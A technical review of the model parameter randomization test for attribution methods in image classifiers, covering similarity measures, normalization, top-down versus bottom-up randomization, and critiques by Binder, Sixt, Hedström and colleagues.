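# Repairing the model parameter randomization test for attribution methods: smoothed, efficient and bottom-up versions

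## The original test and its working parts

The model parameter randomization test (MPRT) checks attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. Everything a network learns in training is stored in its parameters, or weights. The test replaces those weights with random numbers and compares the explanations the method produces before and after. If the two are nearly the same, the explanation did not depend on what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and used it to argue that some popular methods produce convincing images that have little connection to the model. Researchers began criticizing the test that same year, and since 2022 they have identified further faults and proposed repairs.

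### Attribution maps and the methods behind them

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which take in an image as an array of pixel values, compute a score for each possible class, and answer with the class that scores highest. An attribution map usually has the same height and width as the image and holds one number per pixel, which represents how much that pixel counted towards the score of a chosen class. A heatmap of these numbers might show whether a classifier answered "gazelle" because of the animal or the grass around it. Researchers have no correct map to compare against, so they have to judge attribution methods by indirect tests.

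The simplest methods use the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, $S(x) = w^\top x + b$, in which the size of each weight $w_i$ gives the importance of pixel $x_i$. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The Gradient method returns these derivatives, $\partial S/\partial x$, with their signs. Saliency returns their absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest across the colour channels at each pixel.

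Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

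SmoothGrad's developers judged the results by eye and chose noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) points out that SmoothGrad is more an add-on than a method in its own right, because $E$ can be any gradient-based method.

Input×Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. In a linear model the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. The price, which Smilkov and colleagues note, is that a pixel with value zero can never appear on the map, however much the network relied on it. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan set out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, typically all zeros,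 to the real one:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i S(z_\alpha)\, d\alpha, \qquad z_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\bar{x} + \alpha x$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the image a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, and $\partial_i S$ is the derivative of the class score with respect to pixel $i$. Integrated Gradients uses a path because of saturation, where a feature matters a great deal to the score but can still have a derivative near zero at the image itself. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states formally that the scores sum to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

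A second family of methods changes the rules of the backward pass, the sweep from output to input that computes gradients. The networks in question mostly use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and output zero for the rest. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues' *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), runs the ordinary backward pass but also sets to zero every negative gradient that arrives at a ReLU unit:

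$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $f^l$ is the activation from the forward pass and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal propagated back from the layer above. The resulting maps are clean and sharp. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and propagates it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator in this division to keep it away from zero. LRP-z+ divides the share among the positive contributions only.

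GradCAM and GradientSHAP also recur. GradCAM uses the coarse feature maps from the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and drops the negative values. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. GradientSHAP draws random baselines and random points on the path from baseline to image. At each point, it multiplies the gradient by the difference between image and baseline, then it averages the products. The result approximates Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players.

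### From trained weights to a curve

For any of these methods the test runs in the same way:

1. Compute the attribution map $e$ for a test image and a class, using the trained model.
2. Overwrite the weights of one or more layers with random draws.
3. Compute the map $\hat{e}$ for the same image and the same class, using the damaged model.
4. Normalize both maps so that their scales match.
5. Compute a similarity $\rho(e, \hat{e})$ between them.
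6. Repeat for further layers, average over many images, and plot similarity against layer.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the result for a network of $L$ layers as

$$\hat{q}_l = \rho(e, \hat{e}_l), \qquad l = L, L-1, \ldots, 1$$

where $\hat{e}_l$ is the map after random numbers have replaced all the weights from the output layer $L$ down to layer $l$. The curve starts at 1, since the undamaged model yields the same map twice. A steep fall means that the map depends on the weights; a flat line means that it does not.

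The formula describes cascading randomization, in which each layer stays randomized as the next ones are randomized, until full randomization leaves no learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an independent version to see which layers a method's maps depend on. They randomized one layer at a time and kept all the others as trained. The two versions gave matching results. Their cascades ran top-down, from the output towards the input, except for one reverse cascade in an appendix figure.

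Later papers have used different versions of the test, so two papers that report running it may have done rather different experiments. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, lists versions that randomize the whole network at once, single layers, or layers one after another in either direction (a cascade). *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a family of attribution methods, randomizes only the last three layers of the image classifier VGG16. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the full cascade and tabulates the similarity at its end, when every convolutional and linear layer is random.

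### Similarity measures

The original study used four measures. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. It ranks all the pixels in each map and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}}(A, B) = \frac{\sigma_{R(A)R(B)}}{\sigma_{R(A)}\,\sigma_{R(B)}}$$

with $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ the ranks, the numerator their covariance and the denominator the product of their standard deviations. The value is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on signed scores and once on absolute values. The difference is large. A pixel that goes from strongly positive to strongly negative moves from one end of the signed ranking to the other, while its place in the absolute ranking stays the same.

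The third measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from the study of image quality. It slides a small window over both maps and compares the two patches at each position:

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. The first factor is high when the patches have similar means, and the second is high when their values rise and fall in the same places. The fourth measure describes each map by a histogram of its edge directions (a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG) and correlates the two descriptions.

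Adebayo and colleagues compared Gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with maps of Gaussian noise to find out what a low score means on these scales. The average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. Zero is therefore a sensible floor for the scales, but this also means that a map of pure noise gets the best possible score.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion drawn from a single experiment. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in explanation map of a vision transformer for medical images. After randomization, the map's cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which suggests that it failed the test. But the rank correlation between image patches had turned negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches had dropped to 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. By these two measures, the map had lost nearly all of its original content. The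 paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for smooth maps without negative values. Such maps share a large constant component, which dominates the cosine regardless of finer detail.

### Putting two maps on one scale

Scores from different methods, or from one method before and after randomization, can differ in size by orders of magnitude. These differences in scale affect SSIM, whose formula includes means and variances, but not Spearman correlation, because dividing a map by a positive number preserves the order of its pixels.

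The original 2018 test rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. Hedström and colleagues describe this as rescaling by the minimum and maximum, while Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe it as dividing by the largest absolute value. Either way, one or two extreme pixels set the scale for the whole map. Binder and colleagues object that the maximum is an unstable statistic. Few values fall in the tail of a distribution, so an estimate taken from there varies a lot from sample to sample, and for normally distributed values the maximum grows without limit as the sample grows. The problem is especially bad for gradient maps, because Smilkov and colleagues had already observed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, and that without a cap on those values the displayed map can be almost entirely black.

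Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the mean squared value, or second moment, over the $H \times W$ pixels of the map:

$$\text{norm}(e)_{h,w} = \frac{e_{h,w}}{\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h',w'} e_{h',w'}^2\right)^{1/2}}$$

In a map of 224 by 224 pixels where every score has size 1 except for one outlier of 100, dividing by the maximum shrinks the ordinary pixels to 0.01. If randomization removes the outlier, the same pixels rise to 1, and the comparison shows a hundredfold change caused by one pixel in 50,176. Under second-moment normalization, the ordinary pixels are about 0.91 with the outlier and 1 without it.

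The more familiar standard deviation would be about as stable, but Binder and colleagues reject it because it measures distance from the map's mean, which has no particular interpretation. A score of zero, by contrast, means "no contribution" in all the methods they consider. The normalized values have no fixed range, which makes them awkward to display but doesn't impair comparisons.

Taking the absolute value of an attribution removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Hedström and colleagues therefore do this only for Saliency and SmoothGrad, where they consider the sign uninformative about importance. They keep only the positive part of GradCAM maps and leave the signs of all other methods unchanged.

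### The 2018 experiments and their verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one. They randomized Inception v3 block by block, in 17 steps, replacing biases and batch-normalization variables as well as filter weights.

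Gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the model was random. The most striking case was a network that estimates children's bone age from skeletal X-rays. Its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the network was trained or had entirely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from either map whether the model worked.

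GradCAM passed the test less clearly than the summary suggests. On SSIM, its curve for Inception v3 was at the top of the plot, next to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. A reader using SSIM alone would have put all three methods in the same group.

Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, and SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values also indicated that much of the original map remained. But the rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this difference to the multiplication by the input. When they multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of a gradient, the image's structure still dominated the product, especially for sparse images such as digits on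 a black background. Sundararajan and Taly replied in the same year that Integrated Gradients passes if one tests the signed maps. Binder and colleagues take this reply as a sign that preprocessing skewed some of the original results.

The 2018 paper uses edge detectors to explain how a map could look so plausible without depending on the weights. These classical image filters involve no model, yet their output looks much like that of Guided Backpropagation. The paper supports the comparison with a calculation for a network with one 3×3 convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the neighbouring ReLU units are active. In a uniform region, that activation pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up on the map even when the filter is random.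 The paper makes this argument only for the one-layer case and suggests that something similar holds in deeper networks.

Besides the weight test, they ran a second test that compared maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of the digit.

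### Pass/fail and ranking

The curves from step 6 can support two different conclusions. One is a pass or fail verdict on whether the map responded to the loss of the weights. A failure rules a method out for purposes that depend on the weights, above all debugging a model. A pass is much less conclusive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative in use. The original paper set no numerical cut-off between passing and failing. Guided Backpropagation's flat curves would fail under almost any cut-off, but the verdict on a curve that falls halfway depends on the one chosen. Hedström and colleagues, using a revised protocol, count any change as a pass, and all ten methods described above pass by that standard.

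The other conclusion is a ranking, in which the best method is the one whose similarity falls fastest and furthest. Hedström and colleagues attribute this reading to the 2018 paper, although its authors said they hoped for a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". One can rank methods by the area under their similarity curves, with a smaller area counting as more faithful. This requires assuming that an ideal map would keep no resemblance to its original, which the pass/fail check does not require.

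Binder and colleagues reject that assumption. They accept that a change in the weights should change the explanation, and that the similarity score can serve as a binary test of whether it did. But they argue that the score should not "discriminate between two methods that pass". This seems logically right, regardless of their evidence, because the fact that a map should change does not imply that more change is better. The practice of ranking methods by the score has nevertheless persisted. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges their criticism and describes the test as a complementary diagnostic, but then uses it to assess the relative sensitivity of its methods, treating lower similarity as stronger dependence on the weights.

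Repairs proposed since then address three parts of the test. The first is the order in which layers are randomized, because starting at the output leaves the features of the lower layers in place. The second is noise in the attribution maps, which lowers their similarity whether or not they depend on the weights. The third is the comparison measure, which can score the complexity of each map instead of the similarity between the maps before and after randomization.

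## The order in which layers are randomized

A top-down cascade randomizes the network's layers one by one, from the output back to the input. For most of the test, the network therefore still processes the image with trained filters, and only the layers that turn the resulting features into class scores are random. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful attribution map should then keep some of its original structure. If so, a high similarity score halfway through the cascade can be correct, and a method whose map changes completely may be adding something unrelated to the model.

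### What top-down randomization leaves in place

Binder and colleagues write the partly randomized model as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights and turn the image $x$ into features. The upper layers, $g$, have random weights $\theta_R$ and turn those features into class scores. At each step of the cascade, one more layer moves from $\phi$ to $g$.

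Suppose that changing pixel $x_i$ has no effect on the features. Then it can have no effect on the class scores either, whatever weights $g$ contains. A faithful method should give this pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, so the two maps will agree there. For the Gradient method this follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi_j}\,\frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_i}$$

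The second factor is zero in every term, so the sum is zero for any $g$. Binder and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients, LRP and Shapley values also give low scores to inputs that the model does not respond to.

Binder and colleagues illustrated this with VGG-16, which has 16 weight layers. They kept the trained weights up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps for photographs of a tench, a golf ball and a church. Both before and after randomization, the maps highlighted the outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers holding it, the flagstick and the golf ball, and left the surface of the lake, the grass and areas of bare skin blank. They then computed maps for the summed activations at layer 12, without using a class score, and found much the same pattern, with uniform surfaces already blank at that layer.

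The argument is conclusive for a pixel that has no effect on the features, but few pixels in a photograph meet that condition exactly. For a pixel with a weak effect, the argument supports only a tendency, because random upper layers can amplify weak features as well as strong ones. The illustration also covers only three images and one family of attribution methods.

Some architectures, such as residual networks (ResNets), preserve more than a pattern of blank areas. Their skip connections copy the input of a block of layers and add it to the block's output, so randomizing the weights inside the block leaves the copy intact. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer of ResNet-34 at a time, at four depths. For three images, they plotted all 1000 logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) before and after randomization, and the two sets were clearly correlated.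 They also split the LRP map for one of the randomized blocks into the part that had passed through the skip connection and the part that had passed through the weights. The skip part was practically unchanged. The other part changed a great deal, but it was weaker, so the complete map looked almost the same.

To generalize from this case, they approximate the layers above the block by a linear function. The model then splits into a term that depends on the random weights and a term that does not, and any attribution method $\mathcal{E}$ that satisfies linearity splits in the same way:

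$$\hat{f}(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x), \qquad \mathcal{E}\{\hat{f}\} = \mathcal{E}\{A\} + \mathcal{E}\{B\}$$

The map for $B$ stays constant because $B$ does. A method could get a lower similarity score only by leaving out $\mathcal{E}\{B\}$ or adding noise, and either would make it less faithful.

This argument is convincing when the test randomizes a single layer, which is the case Binder and colleagues' formal conclusion covers. It applies less well to the cascade, which has already randomized the output layer by the time it reaches a residual block. The skip connection still preserves the features, but they pass through random weights on the way to the logits, so $B(x)$ is no longer a constant part of the class score.

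### Why large activations tend to stay dominant

Binder and colleagues' remaining argument applies to any ReLU network, with or without skip connections. The parts of the image that activated $\phi$ most strongly will probably still contribute most to the class scores, even when random weights scramble those scores.

Consider a single unit in the first random layer. Its inputs are activations from $\phi$, none of them negative, and its weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Divide the inputs into a large set $X_L$ and a small set $X_S$, such that every activation in $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as any activation in $X_S$. Each set makes a summed contribution to the unit:

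$$S_L = \sum_{x_l \in X_L} w_l x_l, \qquad S_S = \sum_{x_s \in X_S} w_s x_s$$

Both sums are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are proportional to the sums of the squared activations. The ratio of two such independent variables follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The probability that the small activations outweigh the large ones is the area of its upper tail. Given that the large set's contribution is positive,

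$$P(S_S \ge S_L \mid S_L > 0) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\sum x_s^2}{\sum x_l^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}\right)$$

where $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of activations in the two sets. Binder and colleagues' theorem gives the right-hand side as the probability itself, but their proof establishes it as an upper bound. The condition also matters. Without it, the chance that $S_L$ is positive and $S_S$ exceeds it is only half as large, because $S_L$ is negative half the time.

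If the large activations are ten times the size of the small ones and there are equally many of each, the bound is $\arctan(0.1)/\pi$, or about 3 per cent. If there are nine small activations for every large one, the bound is $\arctan(0.3)/\pi$, or about 9 per cent. The table gives the bound for other values.

| Small activations per large one | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=5$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
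| 1 | 25% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 9 | 40% | 31% | 17% | 9% |

Compared with the 25 per cent in the first cell, where the two sets are interchangeable, a tenfold difference in size has a strong effect, but a twofold difference has only a small effect, which nine-to-one odds more than cancel. These figures also leave out cases where the small set makes a large negative contribution. The bound on the probability that $S_S$ is larger than $S_L$ in absolute value is twice as high, about 6 and 19 per cent for $K = 10$.

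Sums are the right way to compare how much regions contribute in total. But a viewer looking at a heatmap is more likely to notice a region's average brightness, and using averages inverts the ratio under the square root. If large activations are ten times the size of small ones, and there are nine small ones for each large one, the bound then falls to about 1 per cent.

The theorem's practical importance depends on how unequal the activations in real networks are. Binder and colleagues measured this for three trained classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) on 1000 ImageNet images. In each layer they compared activations at a high quantile, such as the top 5 per cent, with those at a low quantile, such as the bottom half, and put the resulting $K$ and set sizes into the formula. The probabilities were mostly low. In some ResNet-50 layers they were close to zero because at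 least half of the activations were close to zero.

Binder and colleagues also prove that, for a unit with positive relevance, an input with a larger positive contribution $w_i x_i$ than another receives an attribution score at least as large in absolute value. The proof covers Input×Gradient, Shapley values and a version of LRP, but not the plain Gradient method, where an input's score is proportional to the weight $w_i$ and does not include the activation $x_i$. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect structure to survive randomization in the attribution maps of the methods it covers, and much less reason to expect it in others.

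The proof also covers only a single unit. Binder and colleagues take the surviving outlines in their VGG-16 maps as a sign that whole networks behave the same way, which is plausible but not proven. The random weights can also turn a strongly activated region from positive to negative evidence, which only a signed map would show. Binder and colleagues agree that the problem is worst for absolute scores.

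Another proven invariance concerns the sign of the relevance. If a logit is positive and the network has no positive biases, any method that distributes the logit additively and assigns none of it to the biases must give more positive than negative relevance in total. This holds for both trained and random weights, although a random output layer produces a positive logit only about half the time.

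These arguments undermine the assumption that an ideal similarity curve drops to zero at once. How much similarity is legitimate depends on the image, the architecture and the depth of the cascade, and none of the results quantifies it.

### Randomizing from the input upwards

Randomizing from the bottom layer up would remove the trained features at the start. Binder and colleagues briefly suggest that this order might have different and more realistic properties, since the large activations that their theorem starts from would no longer be there. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, they add that it might partly address the problem of large activations, but they did not test it. Hedström and colleagues adopted the idea for their own revised tests and ran the first comparison of the two orders.

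Only the order of the test changes. The evaluator first randomizes layer 1, the layer next to the image, and keeps layers 2 to $L$ as trained. The evaluator then randomizes layer 2 as well, and continues layer by layer up to the output layer.

After the first step, the trained layers receive activations unlike any in training. A filter that used to respond to a dog's ear now gets its input from random combinations of pixels. This destroys the features in $\phi$, on which all of Binder and colleagues' arguments depend.

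Bottom-up order removes what the lower layers have learned, but some of the structure that comes from the image itself can survive. Adebayo and colleagues' calculation for a single convolutional filter showed that edges can appear in a gradient map even when the filter is random. Bottom-up order also does not address another of Binder and colleagues' complaints, that randomization turns a trained model into an implausible one that nobody would deploy.

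Hedström and colleagues compared the two orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photographs, using SSIM on maps with second-moment normalization. They first checked that both orders damaged the classifier to the same extent. In both networks and both orders, accuracy dropped to about 0.001 as soon as one layer was random, which is chance level for 1000 classes. Bottom-up randomization therefore did not produce different curves by breaking the classifier sooner.

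The similarity curves nevertheless differed considerably. SSIM fell faster in bottom-up order, and the area under the curve was generally smaller, which counts as a better result. The gaps between methods also shrank. The most conspicuous change concerned LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had seemed almost unaffected by the weights in top-down order and now appeared far more sensitive to them. (Readers who look up the plots should note that the caption labels the lower row "top-down" although it shows randomization from the lowest layer to the highest.)

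Reversing the order barely changed the ranking of the methods. Hedström and colleagues suspect that other influences, above all SSIM's sensitivity to noise, kept the ranking stable. In their main text, they cite the same experiment as evidence that the order affects how the test ranks methods, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The reversal mostly changed how far apart the methods were, so it matters more for judging whether a curve is suspiciously flat than for ranking methods.

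To find out why the curves fell faster, Hedström and colleagues used LRP-ε to explain the output of an intermediate layer $l$ instead of the class score, and sorted the resulting values into 100 bins by size. Then they randomized either only the first or only the last layer with weights, recomputed the explanation, and averaged the change $|\hat{e}_l - e_l|$ in each bin. They did the same for the output layer. Randomizing the first layer changed the explanations of both the intermediate layer and the output. Randomizing the last layer changed only the explanation of the output, and changed it less than randomizing the first layer did. They conclude that bottom-up randomization affects the model's reasoning more than top-down randomization does.

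Half of this result was guaranteed, because an intermediate layer's output does not depend on the layers above it, so randomizing the last layer cannot change the explanation of that output. The comparison at the output layer is more informative, but random weights can easily change a map's scale, which by itself increases the absolute difference. Using LRP-ε narrows the result further, because it behaves much like a gradient-based method. The analysis does not explain why the curves for LRP-z+ and Guided Backpropagation changed so much.

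### What bottom-up order can hide

Both cascades end with every layer randomized, so the last point on a method's curve must be the same in either order, apart from chance differences between draws. For example, if LRP-z+ ends low in bottom-up order, it ends equally low in top-down order, and the two curves can differ only before that point.

This suggests a less favourable explanation for the improved scores. Suppose a network has 16 layers, an attribution method's maps depend only on the weights of the lowest four, and the similarity to the original map drops from 1 to 0.2 as soon as any layer the method uses is randomized. In top-down order, the first 12 steps leave the map unchanged, so the average similarity is 0.8. In bottom-up order, the first step already changes the map, so the average is 0.2. A method that depends on all 16 layers would score 0.2 in both orders, so only top-down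 randomization would distinguish the two methods.

The example is artificial, and the objection is inferred from how the cascades work rather than from experiments. But the defect is serious, because the upper layers decide which class the network chooses, and a map that does not depend on them cannot explain that choice. Bottom-up order starts with the lowest layers and tests whether a map depends on the weights somewhere in the network, which is a weaker property than dependence on the layers that make the decision.

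There is good evidence that real methods have this defect. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined eight modified backpropagation methods, among them LRP and Guided Backpropagation, and found that all but one produced maps that were nearly independent of the later layers. They also worked out why this happens for the rule behind LRP-z+. At each layer, the rule multiplies the vector of relevance scores by a matrix $Z_l^+$ that contains each input's share of the positive contributions. The final map is thus the product of a chain of matrices with the relevance at the output:

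$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r_n$$

None of these matrices has negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ for two vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying any vector $v$ by such a matrix gives

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The bracket is a single number, so whatever relevance $v$ arrives from the upper layers, the result is the same map $c$ multiplied by some factor. Normalization removes the size of that factor, so at most the sign can change.

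A small example shows how quickly this can happen. The two columns of the matrix with rows $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ and $(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. In the square of the matrix, the similarity is 0.976, and in its fifth power it is 0.99997, so the columns are almost parallel. Multiplying a vector by the fifth power gives a combination of these columns, which retains hardly any information about the vector except its scale. The gradient is also a product of matrices, but these contain negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues found that it does not converge in this way.

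They tested the theory on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. In one experiment, the usual top-down cascade, SSIM for the affected methods stayed close to 1 even after convolutional layers had been randomized. On its own, this result would be open to Binder and colleagues' objections, since the lower layers were still trained and might explain the similarity.

Two other experiments are harder to explain away, because they left the network's trained weights unchanged. In one, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For the affected methods, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This range fits Binder and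 colleagues' view that explanations based on the same features should have much in common. But shared features cannot fully explain a similarity near 1 if other methods produce clearly different maps for the same networks.

The other experiment measured the convergence directly. Sixt and colleagues set the relevance at an upper layer to a random vector, did the same with a second random vector, and propagated both back through the trained layers below. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two results, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. If the upper layers influence the map, the results should differ. In convolutional layers they computed the cosine separately at each location, so that areas blank in both results could not inflate it. For nearly all the modified backpropagation methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the median for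 the LRP-z+ rule was above 0.999999.

The exceptions support the theory. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, lets positive and negative relevance influence each other during the backward pass, and it did not converge. It converged once Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing. The basic version of LRP, which keeps negative contributions, did not converge either, because it is equivalent to Input×Gradient in a network of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling. LRP-ε differs from this basic version only by a small constant, which Hedström and colleagues set to one millionth, so their layer-by-layer analysis used a method that does not have this convergence problem.

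Sixt and colleagues randomized only from the last layer to the first, so the following account of the reverse order is again an inference. The vector $c$ comes mainly from the matrices at the start of the chain, which depend on the weights of the lowest layers. Randomizing layer 1 therefore changes $c$ immediately and the similarity falls, even though the upper layers still have no influence on the map. Hedström and colleagues observed this pattern for LRP-z+, with a nearly flat curve for top-down randomization and a steep one for bottom-up. They interpret it as a sign that top-down randomization had been unfair to the method. For LRP-z+, however, the comparison between classes makes it more likely that the flat curve reflected a real fault and that the bottom-up order concealed it.

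The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, which applies a ReLU to the signal at each step back, so the result is not a plain product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues still found the same lack of sensitivity to the upper layers. In the 2018 experiments, Guided Backpropagation maps had stayed identical even when the early layers were random, but Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the code had caused this. In their own runs, the maps do respond to the early layers. The remaining criticism is that Guided Backpropagation depends too little on the later layers, and bottom-up randomization is poorly suited to detecting that.

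Sixt and colleagues' results also bear on the VGG-16 maps that Binder and colleagues used to show that irrelevant features stay irrelevant. Those maps used a composite form of LRP, with the basic rule in the final dense layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested a similar composite on the same network. When the weights changed, the maps changed mainly in the brightness of whole regions, while the details within each region stayed the same. They attribute this to convergence in the convolutional layers. The outlines of fish and flagsticks may therefore persist partly because the network preserves those features, as Binder and colleagues argue, and partly because this kind of LRP cannot alter them, and an experiment with a single family of methods cannot separate the two explanations.

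How much the defect matters depends on what the attribution map is used for. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In that task, local, low-level features are sufficient evidence and nothing in the image suggests a competing diagnosis, so a map that depends mostly on the lower layers might still be useful. It would be much less useful for explaining why a classifier mistook one object for another in a crowded scene.

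Hedström and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, which is to compare only the trained model with the fully random one. This avoids the question of order, but a method that depends on any layer at all can still pass. Running both cascades and looking at the shapes of the curves is more informative. A map that hardly changes until the top-down cascade reaches the lower layers, but changes at the first bottom-up step, gets most of its content from those lower layers. Comparing maps for different classes can then help show whether the cause is the method or the surviving features. Hedström and colleagues write that bottom-up randomization needs further empirical validation.

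### Scaling the expected change to the model's own change

Reversing the order indirectly addresses Binder and colleagues' objection that the test requires the map to change more than the model has. A more direct approach would be to measure how much the model has changed and require a corresponding change in the map. They sketch two ways to do this.

One option is to leave out the pixels that the unrandomized layers do not respond to. An evaluator would attribute the activations of an intermediate layer to the input, as in the VGG-16 illustration, and compute the similarity only over pixels with nonzero scores. Blank areas such as lakes and lawns would then no longer raise the similarity of faithful maps. The approach is somewhat circular, because the evaluator needs a trustworthy attribution method to select the pixels on which to judge attribution methods. Exact zeros are also rare in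 practice, so the evaluator would have to choose a threshold. A map of pure noise would also still do well on the remaining pixels.

The other approach is to separate out the part of the model that randomization does not change and test only the explanation of the rest. In a ResNet, this means excluding whatever passes through the skip connections. This is straightforward in principle for gradients, because Sixt and colleagues write the derivative of a residual block as $I + G$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection and $G$ from the weighted layers, and the two terms can be followed separately. LRP allows a similar split, as the maps by Binder and colleagues show. The split is not available for methods that treat the network as a black box, and it does not apply to networks without skip connections.

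Binder and colleagues concede that such refinements have to be tailored to each architecture. The original test needed no such tailoring, which was much of its appeal. Anyone with a network and an attribution method could run it, and the results were at least nominally comparable.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, pursue the same aim without tying it to an architecture. Their criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF), concerns the alignment between explanation and model and, as the title indicates, relates distortions of one to distortions of the other. Under such a criterion, an explanation can change little without failing if the model has also changed little. GEF incorporates existing perturbation-based tests and requires no threshold. It uses differential geometry because both the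 model and the explanation are nonlinear, so straight-line distance can misrepresent how far either has moved. They applied GEF to language, image and tabular tasks, and to explanations including local linear approximations and text written by large language models.

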